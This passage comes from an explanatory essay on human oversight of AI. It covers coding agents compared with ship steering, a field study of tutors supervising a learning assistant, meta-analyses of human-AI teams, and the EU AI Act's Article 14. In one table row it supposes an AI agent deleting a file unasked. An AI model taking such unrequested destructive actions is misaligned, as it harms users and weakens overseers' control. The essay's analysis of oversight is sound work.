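| Known, bounded task | Hold a course | Almost any programming job, by steps nobody can list in advance | No |
| Measurable error | Degrees off course | Tests catch some faults, but much of the work has no single right answer | In part |
| Stable machine | Responds to the rudder much as it did yesterday | Can act differently on the same request, and changes with each new model | No |
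| Trained operator | A helmsman | Anyone from an expert to a beginner | Sometimes |
| Time to act | Usually minutes | Unlimited while the agent waits for approval, but perhaps none if it deletes a file unasked | Depends on the setting |

Engineers can measure a ship's heading error in degrees, but they have no such measure of how badly a program is organised, and without one they can't write a control law like Minorsky's or calculate a phase margin. An operator's experience also becomes less reliable when the machine's behaviour changes. McRuer's operators quickly noticed when a stick began to behave differently, but a programmer whose agent has changed may not find out until one of its mistakes causes trouble.

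The comparison is more complicated for time. An agent that waits for approval gives its user far longer to decide than the Tupolev's crew had, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce material faster than people can meaningfully review it. The user therefore has enough time for any single decision but not for all of them.

The research on attention depends much less on these conditions. Mackworth's pointer and Parasuraman's simulated engine gauges were very different displays, but both required a person to watch for a rare fault, as a programmer does when approving commands. The older systems did not always meet the conditions either. Specialists could not agree on the right antibiotic for MYCIN's patients, and chaff deprived SAGE's operators of the stable tracking they relied on.

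Developers can also restore some of the conditions by confining an agent to one folder, keeping the same version of the model for a whole project, or requiring the agent to pass tests written by somebody else. Each of these makes the agent less flexible, and flexibility is the main reason to use one.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, October 2026) reports a three-month field study of oversight with neither a measurable error nor a closed loop. Eight university tutors supervised an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week and write comments on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors skipped most of the 2,493 interactions.

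The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. The comments changed the assistant only once, in week 9, when the researchers used them to rewrite its instructions. At the same time, the researchers added five features to the tutors' screen. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for discussing them with one another. They could also message students directly. After these changes, they were still unsure whether their work mattered.

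The tutors also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves. One tutor noticed having criticised the assistant in one chat for the opposite of what seemed wrong in another. A helmsman did not have this problem, because the officer gave him a course. Faas and colleagues argue that no screen design can fix the tutors' inconsistency, because somebody in charge first has to decide how much help the assistant should give.

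The study is small, and the tutors used the new features for only about three weeks. It measured how the work felt to them, so it can't show whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes.

### Are people and AI better together?

Many experiments do measure results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 of them, published between 2020 and mid-2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, then did the same for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, using 420 papers. Both analyses express differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary, so that they can compare unlike tasks:

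| Comparison | 2024 analysis, mostly older AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helped the person, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. In the 2024 analysis, the pair beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

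In one experiment, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. If the partners' mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right about 95% of the time on the birds (1 − 0.19 × 0.27) and 88% on the reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27). People who knew birds came close to 95% because they could often tell when to trust the AI. On the reviews, the pair did worse than the AI alone because people could barely spot a fake and so had little basis for overruling the AI.

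In the 2024 analysis, tasks of choosing among fixed options showed a loss of 0.27, while tasks of creating something showed a gain of 0.19. The gain could have been chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was probably real. Generative AI still shows a loss on average, despite the hopes this result raised.

In the 2024 analysis, explanations from the AI made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Results were also better when the person and the AI did separate parts of the job. The MASAI trial divided mammogram reading in a somewhat similar way, with the computer selecting which images needed a second reader. Both patterns are only correlations, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test them.

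The 2026 comparison with the better partner comes from only 54 experiments, and removing the outliers shrinks the loss to 0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, with limited human checking. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used weaker models than those now on sale. The 2024 result suggests that as AI gets stronger, giving a person the final say will more often lower average performance. But an overseer may be there to stop a rare disaster, and average scores are a poor measure of that.

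### What Article 14 asks

European law will soon require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring. This requirement, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it, partly because technical standards were missing. The regulation has been in force since 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

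Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, whoever supplies the system must make it possible for overseers to do five things:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The older evidence suggests that people can oversee an automated system when decisions are few and slow and they have other information to check against. A recruiter who must review hundreds of scored applications in a day has none of these advantages. Spotting anomalies is the hardest part of oversight, because people with other work to do tend to miss failures in a system that is usually reliable.

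Skitka's training experiment showed that knowing about automation bias only partly protects people from it. More recently, the EU Policy Lab (2025) found that recruitment and banking professionals followed an AI's advice just as often whether or not its designers had programmed it to be fair. In a University of Washington study of 528 people, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants treated white and non-white applicants equally when working alone but copied the bias of a biased AI. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts too much of the duty on suppliers and does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of automation bias.

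A stop button is easy to add, but the system may have no safe state to stop in. Utah's ventilator could stay at its current settings until a clinician came. But an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them unusable, and whoever takes over has to work out what it had already done.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A second person made no measurable difference in Skitka's experiment, but the pairs worked together at one set of displays, so it matters that these checks are separate. If both people see the same photograph beside the same computer-generated score, they could easily make the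 same mistake, just as the *Royal Majesty*'s two position estimates shared the same error.
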